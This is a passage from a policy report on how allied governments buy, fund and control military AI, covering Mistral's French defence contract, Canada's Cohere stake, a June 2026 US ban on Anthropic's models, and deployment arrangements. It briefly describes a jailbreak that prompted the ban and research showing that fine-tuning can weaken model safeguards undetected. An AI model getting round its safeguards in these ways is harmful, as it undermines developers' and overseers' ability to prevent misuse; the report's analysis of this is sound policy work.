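Very little of this money is known to have been paid. Spending may never reach the ceilings, legislatures change budget requests, and Canada will buy its shares in stages, so adding up a row would be meaningless. The table shows that the first claim, that allied military budgets are smaller, is true in absolute terms. The second claim, that allied relations with developers are based on sponsorship and American ones on contracts, fits some countries much better than others.

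### France buys from Mistral

France is the ally that journalists most often describe as having a national champion, but its armed forces deal with that company, Mistral, mainly through a contract. The two sides first signed a cooperation agreement in March 2025, which TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* describes as groundwork for collaboration and testing. The armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025, the step that brings a French public contract into force, and announced the deal on 8 January 2026.

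The agreement lets the armed forces and the ministry's directorates order Mistral's models, software and services. Marchandon reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that several public bodies attached to the ministry may also order them, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. Mistral said it would run its models on French infrastructure and fine-tune them (train them further) on defence data. Army Recognition expects the army to use them first for paperwork, such as summarising intelligence notes, translating manuals and searching maintenance records. It infers this from Mistral's product list and the breadth of the agreement, as the ministry has not published a list of uses.

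The defence AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. The ministry created AMIAD in May 2024 to turn experiments into equipment that soldiers can use. France has also bought Asgard, a classified supercomputer for AI, so the ministry has its own specialists and computing power as well as a supplier. This makes it better informed than most customers and less exposed to the conflict of interest that Heidy Khlaaf saw in the American contracts.

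Neither the ministry nor Mistral has disclosed the value of their agreement, and outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry spends one million euros a year on Mistral's models or fifty million. The value matters a good deal for comparing the two patterns, though Army Recognition considers it less important than the signal that France wants a domestic AI industry inside its defence planning. Even a published ceiling would reveal little about spending, and only the individual orders would show how much the armed forces rely on Mistral.

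France is sometimes more open than this. Six days before it notified Mistral, the defence procurement agency announced a contract with Airbus to put AI into weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. *Airbus's AI Contract with the French Military* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) gives its value as up to €50 million, a little over a quarter of the ceiling of one of the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts.

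The French state owns a little of Mistral. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, joined the company's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, but ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, supplied €1.3 billion of that. The state has larger stakes in older companies, with about a quarter of Thales and about a tenth each of Airbus and the engine maker Safran. All three work with Mistral on Arcadia, where the French government is the customer, the promoter and a shareholder in the companies involved.

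### Arcadia and the limits of a French champion

Arcadia is a command system that uses AI to combine data from satellites, radars, drones and soldiers into a single picture of the battlefield. France offers it to allies as an alternative to Maven, the American system that NATO bought from Palantir in 2025. The French army planned to take Arcadia to a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Most of the contract money has yet to be awarded. La Lettre reports that the armed forces want companies to compete for it. It describes Thales as campaigning loudly against two quieter rivals, Denmark's Systematic and France's ChapsVision.

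France hoped that the EU would adopt Arcadia as a "European defence project of common interest", which would have made it eligible for a dedicated pot of EU money. The European Commission's *Proposition de décision d’exécution du Conseil* (2026), dated 3 July, recommends five of the nine projects that member states had submitted. The Commission turned down the other four, including Arcadia and a plan for a shared European store of defence data for AI. The French press reported Arcadia's failure in October 2026.

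The Commission rejected all four projects because their aims were unclear and they were not yet mature enough, including in their ambition to bring together the range of companies and products in the field. Each of the five successful projects had at least 15 participating countries. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) summarises the verdict as "too typically French", although about ten manufacturers from several countries were on the shortlist of bidders. That fairly describes the second reason but leaves out the unclear aims. The Commission also saw strong potential in the rejected projects, which can apply again and receive EU money for further development in the meantime.

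TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of internal German government notes. According to the notes, Brussels had first set aside €3.3 million in grants, which France tried and failed to keep. That sum is tiny for a programme that will cost billions. Losing the label could hurt France more, because it would have helped France sell Arcadia to its neighbours.

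Germany is the neighbour that matters most, and the notes show that its officials are wary. They observe that Arcadia's data and technology come only from French companies. They insist that working with it must not undermine Germany's own data platform, though they accept that the two systems will have to exchange information. In July Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had agreed to explore a common military data network, in a declaration that named Arcadia "as well as comparable German solutions". Two governments that want to depend less on Palantir may therefore pay for two systems. *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, warns that Europe risks trailing in defence AI despite its ambitions. The warning is worth taking seriously, partly because small national budgets buy less when each country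 insists on a domestic supplier.

### Canada invests in Cohere

Canada has done nearly the opposite of France. On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the federal government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converts this to about US$1.14 billion. That maximum is more than five times the ceiling of each of the four Pentagon contracts from July 2025, more than all four ceilings combined, and over seven times France's defence AI budget for 2024.

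Canada will get shares in Cohere, and its armed forces will get nothing directly from the deal, whereas the Pentagon's contracts are for prototypes that the armed forces can use. The size of the investment therefore doesn't show that Canada spends more on military AI than the Pentagon pays its main suppliers. The government's announcement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), describes "a commercial investment" made alongside the chipmaker Nvidia, the telephone company Bell and Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets. Prime Minister Carney justified it by Canada's sovereignty, security and prosperity.

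The money is part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion, according to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay Canadian* (Potter, 2026). *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) gives Cohere's valuation as C$36 billion. If Ottawa pays the full amount at that price, it will own between 4% and 5% of the company and have a small share of the votes.

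Cohere accepted five conditions:

- It will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030.
- It will commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by the same year.
- It will keep its Canadian incorporation and its Canadian headquarters.
- It will invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates.
- It will go on working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

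The Canadian government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports. The conditions on jobs and computing are specific enough to check, but the safety condition is not, because it only requires Cohere to continue something it already does and sets no standard that a model has to meet. None of the five conditions covers what an army may do with Cohere's models or gives the government a seat on the board.

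Cohere had already received public money besides the C$240 million for computing. Two federal corporations, the Business Development Bank of Canada and the pension manager PSP Investments, were already shareholders, according to the company's description of itself in WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*. PSP invests the pensions of the Canadian Armed Forces, among others, so Canadian soldiers had a small financial interest in Cohere before their government did.

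The Canadian military is still a minor customer of Cohere, Canada's national champion in AI. Cohere has about 300 customers, including a Canadian bank and the German submarine maker TKMS. On 6 October 2026 Thales Canada announced that Cohere would help it bring AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, into the maintenance of the navy's Arctic patrol vessels and supply ships. The agents will take over some routine administration and logistics under human oversight. The navy ordered the work as an extra task under a support contract that Thales already held, so for now Cohere supplies the navy as the partner of a French arms company. The companies did not give a price. Later uses could include predicting when parts will fail and speeding up operational planning, which would bring the software closer to military decisions.

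Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they planned to merge (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*), and said on 16 September that they had signed the agreement. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, reports that the merger still needed approval from regulators. If they approve it, German authorities that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German will be customers of a company that has promised Ottawa it will stay Canadian.

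However, Canada's condition may be less strict than it sounds. Cohere could keep "a" Canadian headquarters alongside others, and in early October it described itself as having global headquarters in Toronto, San Francisco and Germany. This arrangement suits a company that wants two governments to regard it as their own, but it could become awkward if those governments disagree, for instance over whether Cohere should supply a particular army.

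### Japan, South Korea and the Emirates

The Japanese and South Korean governments also spend more on sponsoring developers than their armed forces spend on buying from them, but they do it through subsidies. Japan's economy ministry set aside about ¥387 billion for fiscal 2026 to develop domestic models, along with data and AI for robots, which is much more than the defence ministry's budget for uncrewed coastal defence. The subsidy is meant to support industry, and accepting it does not commit a company to military work.

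South Korea is running a contest to build a national AI model. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams and promised them about ₩530 billion in support, much of it as computing power and data. The ministry evaluates the teams periodically and drops the weakest. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI for its low scores. It also disqualified Naver, one of the country's biggest technology companies, for using a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, because the rules required entrants to build their models independently.

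The United Arab Emirates goes furthest. State investors hold part of G42, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Because he holds both positions, the government hardly needs a contract to influence what G42 does for the security services. Microsoft also became a shareholder in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion and took a seat on G42's board. The deal came with a binding agreement on security and responsible development, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. It shows that investors can set conditions on how a company's technology is used.

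These cases give the second claim some support. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Emirates matter more to their developers as investors or sponsors than as military customers. But Mistral's link to the French forces is a purchasing agreement, and Helsing, which is mostly privately owned, earns its money from the German state by selling it weapons.

### The United States also buys shares

The American side of the contrast is also out of date, because the US government now buys stakes in companies. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, nearly eight times what Canada may put into Cohere. It paid with grants it had already awarded but not yet handed over, including $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. A month earlier the Pentagon had bought $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines and processes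 rare earths for magnets, and become its largest shareholder. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, one of its regular suppliers.

The US government began investing in technology companies before the Trump administration. In 1999, the CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund, to invest in technology that the intelligence agencies could use. Palantir was one of its early investments.

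None of these companies is a frontier AI developer, so the contrast between buying and investing still holds for frontier developers. The Pentagon negotiated with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic as a customer. But the American government evidently has no objection in principle to owning part of a strategic supplier, and it has spent more on doing so than any of the allies in the table. It has not bought stakes in the large AI developers, perhaps simply because they have had no trouble raising money elsewhere. Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion in total before the autumn of 2026, so a government could make a difference to it with a sum that would matter little to OpenAI.

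### What a stake does to oversight

Whether a government that funds an AI developer gains more say over military use depends on the conditions it sets. Shares alone give Canada very little say. A bigger holding doesn't necessarily help, since the US government agreed to take no seat on Intel's board and, with some exceptions, to vote as the board recommends. The payment schedule is a better tool for Canada. Its conditions covered jobs and data centres, but it could also have made an instalment depend on a rule about surveillance or targeting, or on an independent test of Cohere's models. A military customer can write limits into an order without owning any shares, and for most purposes that is more direct.

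A government that part-owns a company has a financial motive to overlook its problems, but Canada's is small because C$1.6 billion is well under 1% of what its government spends in a year. The political motive is probably stronger. At the announcement, Prime Minister Carney said, "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed." A scandal over military use would endanger the promised jobs, the computing investment and a project he launched in person. The stake adds to a temptation that would exist anyway, because ministers also have a political interest in an ordinary contractor that employs many voters.

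There is no well-documented case yet of an allied government ignoring misuse to protect an AI company it sponsors. There is some evidence that sponsors can be strict. South Korea threw out its best-known entrant, Naver, for using a foreign component, and the European Commission turned down Arcadia, a project France had lobbied for, because it did not involve enough of Europe. Both decisions were about industrial policy, so they don't show that sponsors would be as strict about how a model is used. The Commission's published criteria cover competitiveness, military usefulness and breadth of participation, and the assessment in its proposal does not discuss how commanders would use Arcadia to choose targets.

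A stake may also change what happens when a company refuses a military request. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's business at no direct cost to the Treasury. If Ottawa threatened Cohere in the same way, carrying out the threat would destroy its own investment, so the threat would be less believable. Part-ownership might therefore protect a supplier that wants to refuse. But a company waiting for its next instalment from the government has a reason to agree, and it may do so before the disagreement leads to a threat. The public would then learn much less about the disagreement than it learned about Anthropic's from the company's lawsuits.

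## How far allied forces depend on American suppliers

A military AI system has four layers, and an army can buy each from a different country. Chips do the computing. A cloud, meaning data centres and the software that runs them, gives users access to the chips. The model runs on those chips, and integration software connects the model to maps, sensors and intelligence databases and shows commanders the results. Sceptics say that allied forces are less independent than their governments suggest, which is true of some of these layers but not others.

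How soon an army is affected by losing a supplier also depends on what the supplier provided. Chips already installed keep working even if the seller's government bans further exports. An army can lose access to a model on the developer's servers within hours. Integration software may run for some time without updates or repairs, but it is probably the hardest layer to replace, because staff have organised their data and routines around it.

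### Chips and cloud

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run large models, and even projects meant to increase national independence use American hardware. France chose the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telephone company Orange over a French bidder, Atos, to build Asgard, the armed forces' classified supercomputer. Isambard-AI, the British government's supercomputer in Bristol, runs on Nvidia chips.

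The United States depends on its allies for chips too. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all hold important positions in the supply chain, including in advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. If Washington cut off an ally's chips, it would risk retaliation from countries its own industry needs. The allies have no comparable leverage over American cloud services or AI models.

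Google has won several recent military cloud contracts. BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, signed a framework agreement with it in May 2025 for an air-gapped cloud in BWI's own data centres. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google in September 2025, and NATO's communications agency bought an air-gapped Google cloud that November for the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland. In 2021, the Financial Times reported that the British intelligence agencies had chosen Amazon to host classified material.

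American companies also own or supply much of Britain's civilian computing. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the two governments' September 2025 Tech Prosperity Deal. The deal has since stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital services taxes. Although the dispute has nothing to do with defence, it shows that the American government is willing to use Britain's interest in American technology and markets to seek concessions on other matters.

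### Palantir and the integration layer

Britain's largest published commitment to an American supplier of military AI software is to Palantir. On 18 September 2025 the government announced a partnership with the company, which DSEI Gateway News' *UK announces GBP1.5bn partnership with Palantir* (2025) describes as worth £1.5 billion. Palantir would put its European headquarters in London. The two sides would look for defence work worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Some of that work would speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

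The firm commitment is smaller. The Ministry of Defence's official notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), records a £240.6 million contract, signed on 30 December 2025 and running from April 2026 to March 2029. That is more than three times the value of the earlier partnership reported in ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*. At about $320 million, it also exceeds the ceiling of each of the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with the four developers.

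The ministry awarded the contract without a competition. It wanted software that supports "live operational decision making" and works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. Allies that fight together benefit from compatible software, but each ally that buys Palantir's gives the others more reason to buy it. The performance targets in the notice cover availability, technical support and social commitments such as jobs, but not how quickly the ministry could move to another supplier. The contract itself may cover that.

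Britain has alternatives to Palantir. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a £900 million framework with 26 suppliers for ASGARD, a British Army targeting programme unrelated to the French supercomputer of the same name. According to Computer Weekly, the suppliers include Anduril and Oracle from the United States, but also Helsing from Germany, Leonardo from Italy, and QinetiQ, BT and Faculty from Britain.

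NATO depends on Palantir for the same layer, through Maven. France and Germany are moving away from Palantir, at least in domestic intelligence. The German Marshall Fund reports that the French agency, the DGSI, announced in June 2026 that it would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart has also changed suppliers. These cases show that a government can leave Palantir even after coming to rely on its software, although the agencies involved are not armies.

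| Customer | Cloud | Model | Integration software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google for defence, Amazon for intelligence agencies | No advanced American model publicly confirmed in operations | Palantir, with British and other suppliers |
| France | French infrastructure for Mistral's models | Mistral | Arcadia, still in development |
| Germany | Google software in the armed forces' own data centres | No advanced American model publicly confirmed in operations | The armed forces' own data platform, and Helsing's weapons software |
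| NATO | Google for one centre | Undisclosed language models | Palantir's Maven |

### Whether European forces use the most advanced models

The entries for models rest partly on Simon Grimm's claim that no European military or security agency is publicly known to use frontier AI in its operations. He uses "frontier" to mean models as good as the best American ones, so French use of Mistral does not contradict his claim. He made the claim around 9 June 2026, and most of what has become public since then supports it.

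The closest thing to a counterexample is NATO. When its military headquarters bought Maven, it said the system uses large language models but did not name them, and NATO is an alliance rather than a European army. The British ministry's notice about Palantir names no model either. In early June the European Union negotiated an agreement to give its civilian cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards of another Anthropic model, but this was testing rather than operational use.

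Grimm relies on an absence of public records, and armed forces keep much of their intelligence and cyber work secret. His examples suggest that the difference could be large. Grimm writes that the National Security Agency uses Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, while late in 2025 the European Commission was still using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Commission staff could not use such closed models on private material and had to use old versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The Commission is a civilian body, so its experience is weak evidence about armies, but it shows that slow purchasing and strict data rules can leave a European institution with older models even when American companies are willing to sell.

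British commanders want to catch up. In June the chief of the defence staff, Sir Richard Knighton, said that forces that can exploit new models as they appear, every six months or sooner, would have a clear advantage. "If we don't, we'll lose," he added, as City AM's *UK defence chief* reports. Within weeks of his remarks, Britain had lost access to the newest models.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that created a process for the government to check the most advanced models for security risks before their release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026). The German Marshall Fund also calls the arrangement voluntary, so Tsiporah Fried appears to be wrong to call it a requirement.

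The following week Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public. It offered Mythos 5 itself only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

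The government's letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The German Marshall Fund reports that Anthropic later found every other model it tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is hard to weigh against the government's evidence because officials never published that evidence.

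On 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity experts, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the signatories regularly used other models for the same work. They also argued that Chinese models were only months behind, so the ban would take tools from defenders without keeping similar ones from attackers. They asked that any future risk assessment follow an open and scientific process.

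Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by 16 June American officials were signalling that there was "zero chance" of one. Britain received no exemption even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

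Opposition politicians in London treated the ban as proof that Britain depended on American suppliers. Andrew Griffith, the Conservatives' business spokesman, called it "a disaster for Britain". Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said sovereignty was now "more about code than cannons" (Galbraith, 2026, *Britain cut off from advanced AI after Trump ban*). A parliamentary committee later warned that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology.

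The Commerce Department lifted its controls in stages. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American government bodies and approved companies. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) dates this to a few days before 30 June, while the German Marshall Fund dates it to 30 June. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. It now blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* explains. Allied users therefore got back a slightly less useful product, on terms that Washington and Anthropic had agreed between themselves.

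The reaction in the rest of Europe was mixed. The German Marshall Fund found that European and American cybersecurity specialists still trusted one another after years of joint work. It expects European governments to move national security data gradually to domestic systems while businesses keep using American ones. In July the European Commission published a plan intended partly to secure access to advanced models. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had asked G7 leaders for an American-led coalition with agreed rules on access. Such a coalition could make another sudden ban less likely, but it would leave the United States in charge.

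No allied force is publicly known to have lost a system it was using in operations, so the June ban is better evidence about access to new commercial models than about equipment already in service. It still undermines the common reassurances that a good relationship with the developer or with the American government will protect an ally's access. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day, and Britain's closeness to the American government did not help.

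How Anthropic carried out the order may have helped the allies. It could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American companies also lost the models and had their own reasons to press for access to be restored. A developer that could check nationality might cut off only foreigners, and an ally would then have fewer people in Washington pressing for the same thing.

### Who holds the kill switch

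British writers call this power a "kill switch". The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, used the phrase eight months before the ban, arguing that American export controls, sanctions and cloud service terms all reserve a right to end access in line with US foreign policy. Phil Tinline took a more hopeful view of the military side in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (Chatham House, September 2026).

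Whether he is right depends on the kind of switch. As with Grimm's plan, air-gapped computers would protect British forces from a sudden shutdown but not from a ban on new versions, spare parts or visiting engineers. An army could keep fighting with the system it had, which matters a great deal in a short war, but its model would fall behind those of its enemies in a long one.

Dependence on an American supplier can also give a foreign army's victims some protection that a domestic system on closed computers would not, because the supplier can cut the army off. In September 2025, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its cloud and AI services. But the protection is weak if the army can find another supplier, and the Guardian also reported that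 the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. The American government's own cutoff in June had nothing to do with how allies behaved.

American decisions about access have also affected Britain's ability to examine models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays press reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the decision in October. Britain's AI Security Institute is widely regarded as one of the best in the world, but it still needs American permission to test these models.

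### Britain's answer

Britain has responded by making suppliers easier to replace. The government published a £1.1 billion plan for AI sovereignty, and SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750 million of it will pay for a supercomputer and domestic chips. A separate £180 million procurement scheme makes the government an early customer of small British AI companies, which keep the intellectual property they create. The government announced the scheme's first two winners on 2 December 2026.

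The larger award, £3.1 million, went to Arondite, a defence company with 80 employees. Its software, Cobalt, connects AI to the sensors and machines that soldiers use on a mission, and the Royal Navy, the Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already have it. The new project, Sovereign Harness, will let the armed forces replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The ability to switch addresses the Pentagon's mistake of relying on a single model, and would have helped in June if the forces had been using Fable 5 and had a good substitute ready.

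But one American order could still cut off a force's access to all three American models it can switch between. The second award partly addresses this. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. No foreign government could remotely withdraw a model run this way. The company also aims to halve the cost of running the models, having tripled efficiency in earlier work on Isambard-AI. However, the project is for government in general, and the announcement doesn't commit the armed forces to using it.

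Doubleword runs models but doesn't train them, so Britain would still rely on foreign developers for new ones. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that an organisation in this position has "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". Others decide which new models it can run, even though it controls the ones it runs today.

The sums are also very small. Palantir's three-year contract is worth nearly 78 times as much as Arondite's award, and more than the scheme's entire £180 million budget. Some public money for British AI also goes to American-owned companies. They make up more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund, according to official disclosures reported in *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026).

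The taskforce speeding up the military's use of AI, which Arondite will work with, is also building closer ties with the Pentagon. In September it partnered with the Pentagon's AI office to develop systems that the two countries' forces can use together, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). These aims can coexist, since shared standards can make it easier to change suppliers, but they can conflict if working with American forces comes to require American software.

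### Which countries fit the allied pattern

France fits best, because it has a domestic supplier for the model and, if Arcadia succeeds, will have its own integration software too. The chips underneath are largely American, as the sceptics say, but an order like the one in June would not have cut off access to Mistral's models. If Grimm is right about quality, France gives up performance.

Germany depends partly on American suppliers. It has its own military data platform and a domestic defence AI company, Helsing, and it is increasingly reluctant to use Palantir. But it relies on Google for cloud software and has no domestic developer close to the best American ones. Canada, Japan and South Korea fund developers at home, but most of the money is civilian, so the funding is a poor guide to what their armed forces use.

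Britain and NATO are mainly customers of American companies, so counting Britain as an example of the allied pattern makes that pattern look more independent than it is. But Britain lacks the Pentagon's power over those companies, and in June it could only ask Washington for an exemption. If a developer or the American government changes the terms on which British forces use a model, Britain's main protection is the ability to use something else, which it has only begun to fund.

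## Who controls a model once the military holds it

In June 2026 a single American order cut off allied users' access to Fable 5, because Anthropic controlled access to every copy. A ministry with its own copy could have kept using it. How much a developer can see and do after a sale depends on which of four common arrangements it uses to supply the model.

### A model on the developer's servers

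Most office workers use AI models that run on servers the developer owns or rents. The user's prompt travels to those servers, and the answer travels back. The developer can record the prompts, although a contract may limit what it keeps or reads. It can also block an account, replace the model overnight, or run filters that detect forbidden requests.

This makes faults fairly easy to fix, as when Anthropic worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on Claude's refusals. It also makes the service easy to end.

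### A model in a classified government cloud

For secret work, the US government uses data centres with no connection to the public internet, which only people with security clearances may operate. The developer hands over a copy of the model, a cloud company loads it there, and analysts use it through government networks, where their prompts stay. Several companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run large clouds. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle, another cloud company, to the seven companies that the Pentagon first announced.

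Claude Gov is an example. As the San Francisco case showed, Anthropic could neither see into the Pentagon's copies nor control them.

OpenAI may have kept more access, because its engineers can work alongside the military. In a post about its agreement on 28 February, OpenAI said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems there and keep staff with security clearances involved. If it does all this, it can see far more than Anthropic could. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because the government blacked out the contract's section on oversight. The documents on Google and xAI obtained by The Intercept contain no such section, but the government has yet to release those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one.

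### A closed model on the army's own computers

In an on-premise deployment, the developer delivers the model with the software to run it, and the customer's staff install both on machines they manage. The model can still be closed, meaning the public cannot download its weights and the customer may not pass them on. The developer learns of a fault only if the customer reports it. When the work is secret, the customer may have to describe the fault without showing the prompt that caused it. The developer corrects the model and sends a new version, which the customer can test, install or decline.

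Cohere's private deployments fall into this category, and Mistral's work for the French armed forces probably does too. Army Recognition lists on-premise computers and private clouds among the options Mistral offers, but the French armed forces ministry has not said which options it uses for which tasks.

Mistral also plans to fine-tune models on French defence data, a service it sells to customers generally, as Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* explains. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights. If the data is secret, the ministry has good reason to keep those weights secret too, so the fine-tuned version of an open model can be closed.

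Fine-tuning affects control in two ways. If Mistral's engineers prepare the data, they will learn a good deal about what the ministry wants the model to do, even if they never see a prompt afterwards. The training can also damage the model's safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which users weakened safeguards by accident and standard tests did not detect the change. France's defence AI agency, AMIAD, has specialists who could run better tests, but it has not published any results.

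### Open weights that the military runs alone

An army can also download an open-weight model from a public website and run it on its own chips. It needs no contract, and the developer may never find out. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts this independence as a benefit because no provider can change such a model or take it out of service.

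The hardware is expensive for a small business but not for a defence ministry. The standard version of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Staffing is a bigger obstacle, since the army has to find and fix faults itself. KIberblick reports that Mistral has seen signs that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier, and that the company intends to improve the safeguards over the coming months. Anyone running a private copy will get those improvements only by installing a new version.

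| | Developer's servers | Classified government cloud | Closed model, on-premise | Open weights, run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the prompts? | The customer and, within the contract's limits, the developer | The military and any cleared staff it admits | The military | The military |
| Who can change the model? | The developer | The developer, through new versions that the military accepts | The developer, through new versions; the military, if the contract allows fine-tuning | The military |
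| Who can withdraw it? | The developer, within hours | The military; the developer can only withhold later versions | The military; the developer can only withhold later versions | The military |
| Who can fix a fault? | The developer | The developer, with the military's help | The developer, if the military reports the fault | The military or a firm it hires |
| Who can detect abuse? | The developer and the customer | The military, and the developer's staff if they have access | The military | The military |
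| Real cases | Fable 5 before the June cut-off | Claude Gov; OpenAI's models since February 2026 | Cohere's private deployments; probably Mistral's fine-tuned models in France | Any ministry that downloads Mistral Large 4 |

A developer loses most of its control over a model when the model leaves its servers, and it then matters little whether the new computers belong to an American cloud company or a French ministry. Publishing the weights openly reduces the developer's control further, because it cannot refuse to supply the next version to a customer it distrusts unless it stops publishing weights.

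Detecting abuse is harder than the table suggests. The Intercept reports that Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether American forces had used Anthropic's tools in an air strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. Google employees have warned that they may not learn of harmful uses of their company's models because the work is classified, according to the Miami Herald. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data it would need to monitor suppliers' proprietary systems.

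A supplier may not notice abuse even when it runs the servers. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit only after the Guardian reported what the unit was storing. The journalists who detected that abuse would have had a harder time if it had involved a model on an air-gapped computer.

### Which Mistral and Cohere models are open

Mistral's licences vary, despite its reputation for openness. It published the weights of Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell a model, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. It published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026 under a modified version of another common licence, MIT.

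Anyone may run, alter, retrain and share Large 4, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use of it. A ministry can run the model for itself without permission, but a firm that hosts it for a ministry probably needs permission. Doubleword, which will run open models for the British government, might therefore have to negotiate with Mistral before offering Large 4.

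ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, also lists Mistral Medium 3.5 as an open-weight model under a modified MIT licence. Mistral has modified the licence in different ways, so readers can tell little about the terms from that label alone. A 2025 version, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License*, excludes any company with monthly revenue above $20 million. Mistral keeps some other models closed, including Codestral, Embed and Moderation, according to rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*, a guide for readers in Iran.

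Cohere is more restrictive. In March 2025 it released the weights of Command A, a large language model, under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use. Researchers could study the model, but businesses needed a separate agreement to run it. Cohere also sells private installations to governments, which have no right to publish them.

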